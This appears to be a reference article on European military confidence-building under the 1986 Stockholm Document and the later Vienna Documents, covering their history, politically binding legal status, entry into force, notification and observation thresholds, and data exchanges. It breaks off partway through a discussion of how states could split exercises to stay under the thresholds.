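# Politically binding military confidence-building in Europe: the Stockholm and Vienna Documents and their on-site inspections

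## From voluntary notices in 1975 to the Stockholm and Vienna Documents

The Stockholm Document of 1986 and the later Vienna Documents are agreements on military openness among the governments of Europe and North America. Under them, each government tells the others about its larger exercises in advance, lets foreign officers watch the biggest ones, and admits foreign inspectors at short notice. The governments negotiated these rules in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum that opened in 1973 and became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995. It had 35 members, known as participating States, in 1986 and has 57 now. The documents are politically binding, which means that governments accept them as firm commitments but not as obligations under international law.

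A confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM) is an agreed step, such as announcing an exercise, that lets other states check that military activity is not preparation for attack. The zone of application is the territory the measures cover, which is Europe with its adjoining sea area and air space, and later also the former Soviet republics of Central Asia and the Caucasus. Notification means announcing an activity to the other states in writing, normally weeks before it starts. In an observation, the host state invites foreigners to watch troops in an exercise it has announced and sets their programme. In an inspection, foreigners also look at troops in the field, but the inspecting state names the area it wants to visit, and the receiving state may not refuse unless it has used up its quota for the year. An evaluation visit is a single day at a military unit to check the data that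 its government has reported about it.

### The fear of surprise attack

For most of the Cold War, NATO, led by the United States, and the Warsaw Pact, led by the Soviet Union, faced each other across a divided Germany. Many in the West feared that the Pact's strength in conventional forces (troops, tanks and aircraft, not nuclear weapons) would allow it to attack with little warning. *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (Lundin, 2019), an account by a former Swedish diplomat who worked on the confidence-building negotiations, gives the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 as the event that demonstrated the danger.

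Exercises mattered because an army preparing to invade does much the same things as an army preparing to train. Units leave their barracks, draw fuel and ammunition, set up field headquarters and move towards a frontier. A neighbour can usually see this but cannot know what the units will then be ordered to do. If similar manoeuvres take place every year, the neighbour has little reason to mobilise against the latest ones, and mobilising by mistake is expensive and itself looks threatening.

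Czechoslovakia is the standard example. Daniel Povolný, a Czech military historian interviewed for Radio Prague International's *It still impacts Czech opinion on Russia*, found that at least seven Soviet and two Polish divisions gathered on the Czechoslovak border in May 1968 "under the guise of a military exercise". He believes this was a first attempt at the invasion, the Šumava exercise in late June was a second, and a third probably followed at the end of July. This is one historian's reconstruction, and the final decision to intervene came only in mid-August, but exercises had made foreign divisions a familiar sight months before the invasion.

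Lundin retells a story from Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador to the Stockholm talks, who tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, that more openness would serve Soviet interests. Ogarkov unrolled a map of recent joint manoeuvres, on which five arrows ran into West Germany, and explained that Soviet forces trained for offensive operations because they did not intend to wait for an attack as they had in 1941. The anecdote rests on Grinevsky's memory, but if it is accurate, Western planners were right about the kind of war the Pact practised, though this does not prove that Moscow meant to start one.

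A government could also use an exercise to put pressure on a neighbour without crossing a border. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large manoeuvres near Poland while a reform movement there was threatening the pro-Soviet government. Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, a history of these measures, treats the manoeuvres as plain intimidation. One side could also mistake a real exercise for an attack. NATO's exercise Able Archer 83, in November 1983, led the Soviet Union to put part of its military on high alert, although recent historians mostly think escalation to nuclear war was unlikely.

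### The Helsinki measures of 1975

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) was the first attempt to deal with all this. Thirty-five states signed it on 1 August 1975, including the United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe, though not Albania. Its military provisions take up only a page or two of a long text that also covers borders, trade, human rights and much else. Neither superpower much wanted these provisions. According to Darilek, the neutral and non-aligned countries pushed them through because the two alliances were discussing troop cuts in separate talks that excluded everyone else.

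The central provision covered "major military manoeuvres", meaning those with more than 25,000 troops. A state planning one was to notify all the others through diplomatic channels at least 21 days before it began, or as early as possible if it arranged the manoeuvre at shorter notice. The notice gave the manoeuvre's name, general purpose, area and approximate dates, the states taking part, and the type and strength of the forces. States could also choose to announce smaller manoeuvres and major troop movements outside manoeuvres.

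A geographic limit weakened the provision considerably by exempting most of European Russia. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe, in practice chiefly the Soviet Union, had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participating State. Even there, it did not have to give notice if the area also bordered a non-European country outside the conference.

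The Final Act states that notification "rests upon a voluntary basis". States also undertook to invite observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", so a host could invite some countries and leave out others, and it decided case by case how many observers could come and on what conditions. No state had a right to inspect. A government that suspected a neighbour of holding a large exercise without announcing it could only ask about it or consult its own intelligence services.

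The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986), reported from Stockholm on the day the later conference closed, described compliance over the previous decade as ranging from "spotty to non-existent", though this is a correspondent's summary and gives no figures. Darilek raises a deeper objection: an aggressor could announce an exercise, even invite guests to it, and use the reassurance as cover. Other states had no means of checking a notice, so its value depended on the sender's good faith.

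### The road to Stockholm

France proposed a new conference in January 1978. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, which draws on British, French and American archives, describes the plan's two phases, the first for confidence-building measures and the second for cuts in conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals. France's partners in the European Communities backed the first phase but put off deciding on the second.

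The CSCE states argued over the terms at a review meeting in Madrid from November 1980 to September 1983. The mandate they agreed required the new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and to apply to the whole of Europe. The last requirement extended coverage of Soviet territory from the 250-kilometre strip to the Ural Mountains. The states called the new measures "confidence- and security-building measures", adding the word "security" to signal their greater ambition.

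When the conference opened on 17 January 1984, relations between the blocs were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983. In November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles after West Germany's parliament voted to accept new American ones, and the other East–West arms talks stopped soon afterwards. The Stockholm conference was the only East–West arms negotiation left, which is largely why foreign ministers from both blocs came to the opening.

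### Three groupings and thirty-two months of talks

Of the thirty-five states, sixteen belonged to NATO and seven to the Warsaw Pact. The other twelve were in neither alliance, and the neutral and non-aligned countries among them formed the third group. Lundin writes that, in practice, Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland did the mediating. Yugoslavia, though a leading non-aligned country elsewhere, showed little interest in military openness.

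NATO put its proposals on the table a week after the opening. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), which prints the final text with a short history, lists six:

- an exchange of information on how each state's forces were organised and where they were
- annual forecasts of exercises
- 45 days' notice of exercises, at much lower thresholds than in 1975
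- observers at every notified activity
- on-site inspection
- better means of communication

The Warsaw Pact instead proposed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty on the non-use of force, a freeze on military budgets, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe, zones free of nuclear weapons and, last on its list, development of the Helsinki measures. Kosaka reads most of this as a campaign against NATO's new missiles, and Western diplomats dismissed it as "declaratory" because nobody could verify a promise about future intentions. The neutral and non-aligned states pressed for limits on the exercises themselves.

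For most of the first two years the delegations argued about which kind of agreement to write. They ended the dispute with a trade in which the West would discuss the non-use of force if the East would discuss concrete measures. President Reagan made the offer publicly in June 1984, and in December, after Finnish mediation, the conference set up two working groups to cover both subjects. Early in 1985 the Eastern side first proposed specific figures, offering 30 days' notice of exercises with 20,000 or more ground troops. That autumn the American and Soviet ambassadors agreed on an outline of the final document that left out the nuclear pledges, and all thirty-five delegations accepted a working structure that matched it.

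Then the talks stalled again as relations between Washington and Moscow cooled. In spring 1986 the British ambassador reported to London that most diplomats put the chance of agreement at fifty-fifty or less. That summer Britain and West Germany drafted a compromise, which NATO endorsed in mid-July. It dropped the demand for an exchange of military information and raised the alliance's proposed notification threshold from 6,000 troops to 10,000. In late August the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection, and an agreement was close.

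The delegates spent most of the last three days on the notification threshold. NATO raised its figure again, the Soviet Union lowered its own, and they agreed on 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The Madrid mandate required the conference to end on 19 September, so that evening the delegates agreed to stop the conference clock and kept negotiating. They settled the remaining points on Sunday 21 September and adopted the text at a closing session on 22 September. The Stockholm Document is still dated 19 September, so both dates appear in the literature. Its measures took effect on 1 January 1987.

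Robert Barry, who headed the American delegation at the end, described the changes since 1975 at a congressional hearing, published by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe as *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords* (1986). States now had to give 42 days' notice instead of 21 and invite observers from every participating State once an exercise reached 17,000 troops. Barry thought the most significant advance was inspection without a right of refusal, which the Soviet Union had never before accepted on its own territory in an East–West agreement.

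These rules put an attacker in a more difficult position than the Helsinki rules had. As Darilek describes the reasoning, a state that followed them while preparing an attack would risk exposing its preparations to foreign officers, and if it turned the officers away, the refusal would itself be a warning. But some analysts at the time thought a determined attacker could get through a few inspections undetected. Lundin also considers the early inspections too few to prevent a surprise attack, and sees their main value in the principle they established.

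### The Vienna Documents

NATO had failed to get the exchange of information about forces that it wanted, and this exchange became the main subject of the next round of talks, which opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989. The talks produced the first Vienna Document. The participating States have revised it four times, and each version is a complete text that replaces the previous one.

- **1990:** an annual exchange of data on military forces, evaluation visits to check the data, and a procedure for questioning a state about unusual military activity.
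- **1992:** lower thresholds, with notification from 9,000 troops and observation from 13,000, and caps on how many large exercises a state may hold.
- **1994:** an annual exchange of information on defence planning, including budgets.
- **1999:** a chapter encouraging neighbouring states to agree additional measures of their own.
- **2011:** mostly procedural updates, along with a commitment to reissue the document at least every five years.

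The 2011 text is still the latest version. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (4 December 2025) describes it as applicable to all 57 participating States, although Russia abandoned it in March 2022. Russian opposition has made updates impossible since 2016. Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only in part, while states elsewhere in the OSCE area still carry out many of its measures.

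## What politically binding means, and how the documents took effect without ratification

The legal status of the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) rests on paragraph 101, which describes the measures as "politically binding" and says they "will come into force" on 1 January 1987. The phrase "politically binding" comes from the Madrid mandate of 1983. Each Vienna Document repeats the formula with a new date. In the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), it appears in paragraph 160 with the date 1 December 2011, one day after the participating States adopted the text.

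"Come into force" is treaty language, and much of the Stockholm text could pass for a treaty. Paragraph 30 mentions a state's "obligation to give notification". In paragraph 26, however, states say they will fulfil their "obligations under international law" and separately stress strict compliance with their "commitments within the framework of the CSCE". The document contains both. Its opening pages restate the ban on the threat or use of force, which binds every member of the United Nations under the UN Charter, and paragraph 16 accordingly describes breaking that ban as a violation of international law. The rules on exercises and inspections carry no such statement. A government that announced an exercise a week late would break a political commitment but not international law.

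### Telling a treaty from a political commitment

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as an agreement governed by international law. Whether a text meets that definition depends on what the parties intended, and since governments seldom state this, lawyers look for clues. Fastenrath's *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents* (1997) reviews the usual clues and finds that none is reliable by itself. The title is weak evidence, because governments name their agreements as they please. Oscar Schachter's *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977), a comment prompted by the Helsinki Final Act, cites a count of 39 different names for treaties. Approval by a parliament suggests that a text is a treaty, but its absence proves little, since many constitutions require approval only for certain kinds of treaty. Publication in an official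 law gazette is not conclusive either, since France printed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its gazette although the declaration is not a treaty.

Precise wording does not prove that a commitment is legally binding. As Schachter points out, treaties of friendship or cultural cooperation are often vague and still bind the parties, while governments sometimes make exact promises on the shared understanding that they are not law. The Stockholm measures are exact promises of this kind. They set a threshold of 13,000 troops, give a state 24 hours to answer a request for inspection, and allow inspectors to enter its territory within 36 hours of the request. The choice of verb is more revealing than the precision. The Stockholm Document uses "will" for the commitments of "participating States", while the papers of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), which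 set ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, use "shall" for those of "States Parties".

Registration is a better clue. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires states to register their treaties with the UN, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contains a clause stating that it is "not eligible for registration". Schachter explains how this roundabout phrase came about. The United States and other Western delegations wanted to make clear that they were making no legal commitment, but the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to an explicit statement in the text that the Final Act was not a treaty. Finland, the host, then confirmed the point in a covering letter negotiated by the major governments. Fastenrath reads the clause as a legal disclaimer. He also thinks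 governments probably wanted to avoid legislative procedures at home that would have delayed or even defeated the Final Act.

The Stockholm Document has no registration clause. It contains a request that Sweden send the text to the UN Secretary-General, and it describes its own status only as "politically binding".

With such words, the Stockholm negotiators left much less room for the kind of dispute that arose over the legal status of the wartime Yalta agreement. The United States printed that agreement in an official series of international agreements, yet told Japan in 1956 that it was only a statement of common purposes with no legal effect in transferring territory. In 1969, a Soviet representative maintained that the agreement created rights and obligations.

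### The dispute over legal effect

Fastenrath considers it beyond dispute that the Stockholm and Vienna Documents are not treaties, but lawyers disagree about whether such texts have any legal effect.

Schachter thought most lawyers would accept that a state incurs no legal responsibility for breaking a non-binding agreement, and that international law does not govern such an agreement. He presents both points as findings about how governments behave, not as matters of definition. He found no case of governments treating a non-binding agreement as a contract that either side may end at will, with compensation due for any breach before then, though in principle they could.

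He nevertheless allowed for indirect effects, mainly through estoppel, the rule that a party may not go back on a position when others have reasonably relied on it. In his example, if governments informally agree how to share out the seats in an international body and then vote accordingly, one of them probably cannot later challenge the election as unlawful.

Fastenrath goes further and treats the CSCE texts as "soft law", meaning rules that are not legally valid in themselves but influence the content of the law. Courts and governments can use the texts to interpret vague treaty provisions and as evidence of what states believe the law to be. The International Court of Justice used the Final Act's principles this way in its 1986 judgment on American actions in Nicaragua, when it set out the ban on the use of force. States can also make political commitments legally binding between themselves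 by writing them into a treaty, as Germany did in several treaties with its eastern neighbours in the early 1990s.

But these examples concern broad principles and minority rights. It is much harder to see how the number of troops that triggers a notification could become general international law.

Fastenrath also argues that good faith protects a state only where it has relied on the agreement and would suffer damage if others ignored it. Anything stronger, in his view, would bring in a legal obligation "by way of the 'back door'". A political commitment also cannot override a treaty. In 1989 Hungary stopped honouring a treaty with East Germany that required it to prevent East Germans from fleeing, and cited the Final Act and other CSCE texts as justification. Fastenrath rejects this because the Final Act itself leaves legal obligations untouched. He thinks Hungary could defend its decision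 only by showing that the treaty violated fundamental human rights and was therefore void.

Anthony Aust, a long-serving legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argued in *The Theory and Practice of Informal International Instruments* (1986) that governments knowingly use such instruments every day and that lawyers should respect the choice. The best-known sceptic, the lawyer Jan Klabbers (2020), traces the idea of a text that is binding but not legally binding largely to one British article of 1953, whose main claim he thinks had little evidence behind it. Klabbers has long held that when governments intend to bind themselves, they make law whether they admit it or not. If he is right, thirty-five governments concluded a treaty in 1986 and several of them bypassed their parliaments. But his view gives little weight to what the governments wrote, and the usual test for a treaty is what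 they intended.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, is now studying agreements that are not legally binding. In June 2026 Rolf Einar Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions from its drafting committee. The Moscow research centre ICLRC says the aim is to help governments distinguish these agreements from legally binding ones, not to turn one kind into the other.

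### What a breach allows other states to do

If a government turns away an inspection team that it had promised to admit, the inspecting state cannot claim compensation or take the refusal to court as a breach of law. It also cannot suspend one of its own legal obligations in reprisal, for example by closing its airspace to the other country's airliners in violation of an aviation treaty. International law permits reprisals only against a state that has itself broken the law.

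The injured state can still respond in any way that is otherwise lawful. It can protest publicly, call off military visits, expel diplomats or cut aid. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion, and Fastenrath notes that states use them far more often than reprisals. The injured state can also stop admitting the offender's inspectors, since it has no legal duty to admit them either. This freedom can cause the arrangement to collapse, because one state's breach gives the others an excuse to stop complying and no legal rule restrains them.

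A breach does entitle the other states to an explanation. Under paragraph 98 of the Stockholm Document, each state may obtain "timely clarification" from any other about how that state is applying the measures. Governments often answer foreign criticism by calling the matter an internal affair. Fastenrath argues that they give up this defence on matters where they have accepted political commitments, and he includes large manoeuvres among these.

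He concludes that the distinction between legal and political commitments matters little in everyday diplomacy. Courts rarely hear disputes between states, and he argues that in the last years of the Cold War, Western governments got results by citing agreed rules at meetings that the other side could not leave without serious political damage. The argument is persuasive for that period, but it depends on a government caring about such damage. If a government did not care, a treaty would not have given the other states much more power over it.

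### The American rules on commitments that are not treaties

A government's constitution also limits what it can promise. Under the United States Constitution, the president may make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The Senate sometimes refuses, as it did with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). Presidents can also conclude executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without a Senate vote, but since the Case Act of 1972 the State Department has had to report them to Congress.

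The Stockholm Document fell outside both procedures. As Schachter recounts, the State Department reads "international agreement" in the Case Act to mean a legally binding one, and excludes documents "intended to have political or moral weight". Congress held a hearing on the new rules but had no vote on them.

A separate law, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, forbids any action that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit" its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless the president acts through a treaty or Congress passes a law. Congress added the words about military significance after the Stockholm Document took effect, so the version in force in 1986 was stricter. Even so, the Stockholm measures complied with it. They required the United States to announce exercises and admit inspectors, and they restricted exercises that it had not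 announced far enough ahead, but they did not require it to cut troops or weapons.

It is less clear whether the law also covers a purely political promise to limit forces, since such a promise arguably does not "obligate" anyone. Governments have made such promises. The papers signed with the CFE Treaty include, alongside the *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990), a political commitment that no party would permanently base more than 400 combat naval aircraft on land in the treaty area. In July 1992 the CFE states, including the United States, also declared ceilings on their military personnel in a political document. *The Last Crisis*, a history of the treaty's ratification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that these ceilings were quite high and that a state that exceeded its ceiling would face international censure.

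Schachter remarked in 1977 that nothing in the Constitution prevented Congress from demanding reports on political commitments too. Congress required such reports in a December 2022 law that amended the Case Act and took effect in September 2023. At least once a month, the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees the texts of new international agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a "significant impact on the foreign policy of the United States", or if a senior member of one of the committees asks for it in writing.

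The definition leaves out instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an agreement on military openness could escape the rule, depending on which part of the government made it. The rule also requires only reporting. Congress can object, hold hearings or withhold money, but its consent is not required. The change came as non-binding agreements were becoming more common. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that these agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements in American practice.

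Such a promise can be fragile when the legislature has not joined in it. In 1908 Japan agreed to limit the emigration of labourers to the United States, on the understanding that the United States would not pass discriminatory laws to exclude them. Both governments kept this informal bargain until 1924, when Congress passed an immigration law that discriminated against the Japanese.

### From adoption to effect

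A political commitment can take effect on any date the governments write into it. A treaty usually takes effect only after enough parliaments have approved it and enough governments have deposited their instruments of ratification, the formal papers that record their consent. The table gives the delay for every Stockholm and Vienna text and three related treaties. The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Adapted CFE Treaty would have replaced the CFE Treaty's limits for the two blocs with limits for individual states.

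| Agreement | Form | Adopted or signed | Took effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | Political | 19 September 1986 | 1 January 1987 | 104 |
| Vienna Document 1990 | Political | 17 November 1990 | 1 January 1991 | 45 |
| CFE Treaty | Treaty | 19 November 1990 | 9 November 1992 | 721 |
| Vienna Document 1992 | Political | 4 March 1992 | 1 May 1992 | 58 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | Treaty | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 3,570 |
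| Vienna Document 1994 | Political | 28 November 1994 | 1 January 1995 | 34 |
| Vienna Document 1999 | Political | 16 November 1999 | 1 January 2000 | 46 |
| Adapted CFE Treaty | Treaty | 19 November 1999 | Never | – |
| Vienna Document 2011 | Political | 30 November 2011 | 1 December 2011 | 1 |

In each of the years 1990, 1992 and 1999, governments finished a political document and a treaty within three weeks of each other, which makes the two easier to compare. The talks on the CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990) and on the CFE Treaty opened in Vienna on the same day and ended within two days of each other. The political document took effect 45 days later, and the treaty almost two years later.

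The gap between the politically binding document and the treaty taking effect was far wider for the 1992 agreements. The Treaty on Open Skies needed twenty ratifications, including those of all the states that had accepted the largest numbers of overflights. The US Senate consented in 1993, but Russia and Belarus did not deposit their ratifications until November 2001. By then the Vienna Document of 1992 had come into force and two later versions had replaced it.

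At the Istanbul summit in November 1999, governments adopted a new Vienna Document and signed the Adapted CFE Treaty. NATO members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised to do at the summit. Only four of the thirty signatories ever ratified it. The Vienna Document did not require ratification, so governments had no similar chance to hold it back after adopting it.

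The comparison does not show the effect of legal form alone, because the treaties also required more of states. The CFE Treaty required them to destroy weapons, and Open Skies let foreign aircraft fly over a country's whole territory. The break-up of the Soviet Union also turned the 22 original CFE signatories into 29 parties, several of them new states that were still setting up their governments. A political document with the same contents might have met resistance earlier, during negotiations.

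### Applying a treaty before ratification

Governments can also shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, which means treating it as binding from an agreed date while ratification continues. The CFE states did this twice. The protocol they signed with the treaty put some provisions into effect immediately for twelve months, including those on information exchange and on the joint body that would oversee the treaty. It did not cover the destruction of weapons or most of the inspection regime.

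By mid-June 1992 the rest of the treaty was still not in force. It could enter into force only ten days after all 29 parties had deposited their ratifications, and eleven had not. Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan seemed unlikely to do so before the CSCE summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July. According to FAS, the American ambassador, Lynn Hansen, concluded that the states would have to apply the whole treaty provisionally. Government lawyers in Washington rejected the idea "totally", and Hansen recalled "a bit of a screaming match". He prevailed, but needed the approval of the president and key senators before he could propose it to other governments.

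All 29 states signed the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) at Helsinki on 10 July. It applied every provision of the treaty for 120 days from 17 July, 606 days after the original signing. It also set the treaty's deadlines to run from 17 July, so that late ratification would not delay them. Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited the last ratifications on 30 October, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November, five days before the 120 days ended.

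Inspections could begin before those last ratifications. In a written answer that December, a British minister told Parliament that Britain had carried out 21 inspections in former Warsaw Pact countries during the 120 days and had received seven (Hansard, 1992).

Provisional application thus let the CFE Treaty operate in full 115 days earlier than ratification alone would have allowed. The states could have saved much more time by agreeing to it in 1990. But a promise to apply a treaty provisionally is itself a legal commitment, so it raises the same constitutional questions as the treaty, and settling them in Washington took a political fight. The CFE Treaty's provisional application also had an expiry date, and the treaty could have lost effect again if a required ratification was still missing by then.

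### The phase-in and the years before it

Under the Stockholm Document, states were to exchange calendars each November listing the large exercises they planned for the following year. The measures took effect on 1 January 1987, too late for the normal rules to cover that year's calendar. Annex II, a statement by the conference chairman, therefore provided for states to exchange their 1987 calendars by 15 December 1986.

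The annex also made an exception for exercises with more than 75,000 troops. Under the new rules, a state could hold one only if it had told the others by 15 November two years before the year of the exercise. For 1987 that deadline had passed in November 1985, ten months before the conference ended, so the annex allowed such exercises in 1987 if states listed them in the December calendar. The weaker Helsinki rules still applied to exercises starting in the first 42 days of the new regime, though states promised to follow the new rules as far as they could. The 42-day notice requirement therefore took full effect only in mid-February 1987.

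The Vienna Document of 1990 had a longer phase-in. Under an annex to the document, states did not have to exchange data on their forces until April 1991, and evaluation visits began only on 1 July, with half the normal quota for that year. The delay for those visits was therefore 226 days from adoption, not the 45 days shown in the table.

The single day in 2011 is also less impressive than it looks, because the new edition partly collected what states had already agreed. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) describes this process, in which the OSCE's military forum had begun adopting changes one by one in 2010.

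Negotiation took most of the time, and governments could not avoid it by choosing a non-treaty form. The Stockholm conference lasted 976 days before the 104 days in the table began, and the measures took effect nine years after France first proposed the conference. If the document had needed ratification and moved at the pace of the CFE Treaty, it would have come into force in September 1988, after two more summers of exercises under the old rules.

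## What states must declare: exercises, troop concentrations and forces

By mid-February 1987, when the transitional rules had expired, a government planning a large exercise in Europe had to notify the other thirty-four states in writing at least 42 days before it began. The OSCE, in an article on the history of the Vienna Document, counts this duty among the 1986 measures that still form the core of the document's early-warning function. Since 1990, states have also had to describe their forces to one another every year, whether or not those forces train.

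### When a state must give notice

Under the CSCE's Stockholm Document, a land exercise required notice if at any point it involved at least 13,000 troops, including support troops, or at least 300 battle tanks. The troops also had to form a division or at least two brigades or regiments, and to train "under a single operational command". The threshold for an amphibious landing or a parachute drop was only 3,000 troops, presumably because a small force of this kind can seize a port or an airfield in the first hours of a war.

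A state must give notice of large troop movements as well as exercises. This applies when it brings a force above the threshold into the zone of application, or moves one within the zone to a point of concentration. The rule covered the American reinforcements that crossed the Atlantic for manoeuvres in West Germany. It also covers an army that assembles near a frontier, even if the state does not call this an exercise.

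Air and naval forces do not by themselves trigger the duty to give notice, so a purely naval exercise in the Baltic needs none, whatever its size. A notice covers aircraft only if the host expects them to fly 200 or more sorties in support of the troops, and ships only if they support the forces ashore.

The host state gives notice, even if none of its own troops take part. A foreign state whose contingent reaches the threshold must also give notice.

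A notice starts with the exercise's name and purpose, the states involved, the level of the headquarters in command and the dates. It then lists the number of troops from each country, along with tanks, heavy artillery, helicopters and planned sorties. The host must also define the area by coordinates, divide the exercise into phases and give the tactical purpose of each. In 1986 states had to give only the number and type of divisions. Since 1990 they have had to name the units down to the brigade or regiment and show where each one belongs in the chain of command. If satellite photographs show a brigade that is not on the list, other governments can ask about that specific brigade.

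### Lower thresholds and foreign observers

The duty to invite observers has a higher threshold than the duty to notify. States lowered both thresholds in 1992 and added new kinds of equipment in 1994, but have not changed the figures since.

| Document | Notice of a land exercise | Notice of a landing | Observers at a land exercise | Observers at a landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | No separate figure | Voluntary | Voluntary |
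| Stockholm 1986, Vienna 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 3,000 troops | 17,000 troops | 5,000 troops |
| Vienna 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 3,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 3,500 troops |
| Vienna 1994, 1999 and 2011 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 3,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 3,500 troops |

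The 1986 Stockholm Document set the observation threshold at 17,000 troops. The copy in the online archive CVCE misprints this as 7,000, which would have required observers at exercises too small to need a notice. Barry gave Congress the figure of 17,000, and the CSCE's 1990 document, which kept the other Stockholm thresholds, also has 17,000.

Until 1992 a state could keep observers away from an exercise with any number of tanks, provided it used fewer than 17,000 troops. The OSCE's 1992 document added a tank threshold for observation. The 1994 document (reprinted in IFSH 1997) extended the duties to give notice and to admit observers to armoured combat vehicles, artillery and helicopter landings.

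Each invited state may send two observers, so a host today could receive as many as 112. The host decides how long they stay, but the programme must run from when the exercise reaches the observation threshold until it falls below that threshold for the last time. Officers brief the observers every day, show them the main combat units and let them talk to commanders and troops.

In 1986 the observers could bring only their own binoculars, and the host had to approve them. Since 1990 they have also been able to use cameras, dictaphones and night-vision devices with the host's approval, and the documents encourage hosts to fly observers over the area. The host may close sensitive sites and chooses which units the observers visit. Observation is therefore a reasonable way to check whether an announced exercise matches its description, but a poor way to find troops that the host has left out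 of that description.

### Calendars and limits on very large exercises

The annual calendars, due by 15 November, give the purpose, area, size and dates of each notifiable exercise planned for the following year. Under the Stockholm Document, states gave a 14-day window for the start of each exercise. The 1990 document replaced this with planned start and end dates. It also required a state with no such exercises to say so, which lets other states tell an empty schedule from a missing calendar. States may add exercises later, but these "should be as few as possible".

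The Stockholm Document prevented states from arranging the largest exercises quickly, though it did not cap the size or number of exercises. A state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed the exercise in its annual calendar. Above 75,000 troops the two-year rule also applied, so the shortest possible warning was about thirteen and a half months. A government that decided in spring to mass 80,000 troops that summer could not call it an exercise without openly breaking the rules. In 1990 states extended the two-year requirement to every exercise above 40,000 troops.

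The 1992 document introduced the first numerical caps. Each state could carry out no more than:

- one exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in two calendar years
- six exercises a year above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks but within that upper limit, of which only three could exceed 25,000 troops or 400 tanks
- three exercises above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at the same time

The 1999 document (OSCE, 2005) allows only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops in three calendar years, and adds thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery to all the caps. The OSCE's 2011 text keeps these limits. They would have restricted Cold War armies, but most European armies are now too small to approach them.

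### The annual exchange of data

Notice of an exercise is more useful to states that already know where the troops are normally based. The 1990 Vienna Document therefore introduced a yearly exchange of data on forces in the zone. States provide the data by 15 December, describing their forces as of the following 1 January.

The army data cover every formation and combat unit down to the brigade or regiment. Each entry gives the unit's name, superior headquarters, peacetime location and authorised personnel strength, and whether it is active or largely unmanned. It also gives the number of each type of tank, armoured combat vehicle, artillery piece and helicopter, and of the bridge-laying vehicles an army needs to advance across rivers. In the same way, states report the bases, personnel and aircraft of air force units and of naval aviation units permanently based on land.

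States also exchange their plans for deploying major weapons in the coming year, including how many they will deploy and whether these will replace older equipment or add to it. They submit their military budgets in a standard United Nations format within two months of national approval. Any state may ask about another's budget during the next two months. The defence-planning exchange added in 1994 covers plans further into the future, because a one-year budget gives little information about the army a country intends to have five years later.

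With the data, an analyst can work out which brigades could reach a given border and notice when one leaves its barracks. But a unit's authorised strength is the number of people it should have, and the real number may be much lower. The data also omit warships. To close this gap and another, the Russian analyst Oleg Shakirov proposes in *The Future of the Vienna Document* (2019) that Russia seek naval measures and information on forces that rotate through other countries, as NATO units do in Poland and the Baltic states.

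A government can also leave equipment out of its declaration. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) lists two types of fighter aircraft and an attack helicopter that Russia omitted from its data for January 2019, although active units in the zone had been flying them since at least 2017. Evaluation visits let other states check the entries for units that a government has declared.

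### How 40,000 troops can avoid notice

The thresholds apply to a single exercise under a single operational command, and the host is the first to decide what counts as one exercise. Suppose a state wants to train 40,000 troops in the same fortnight under the 2011 rules. It could describe them in any of these ways:

| What the state reports | Notice 42 days ahead | Observers | Counts towards the caps |
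|---|---|---|---|
| One exercise of 40,000 troops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four exercises of 10,000 troops | Yes, four notices | No | No |
| Five exercises of 8,000 troops | No | No | No |

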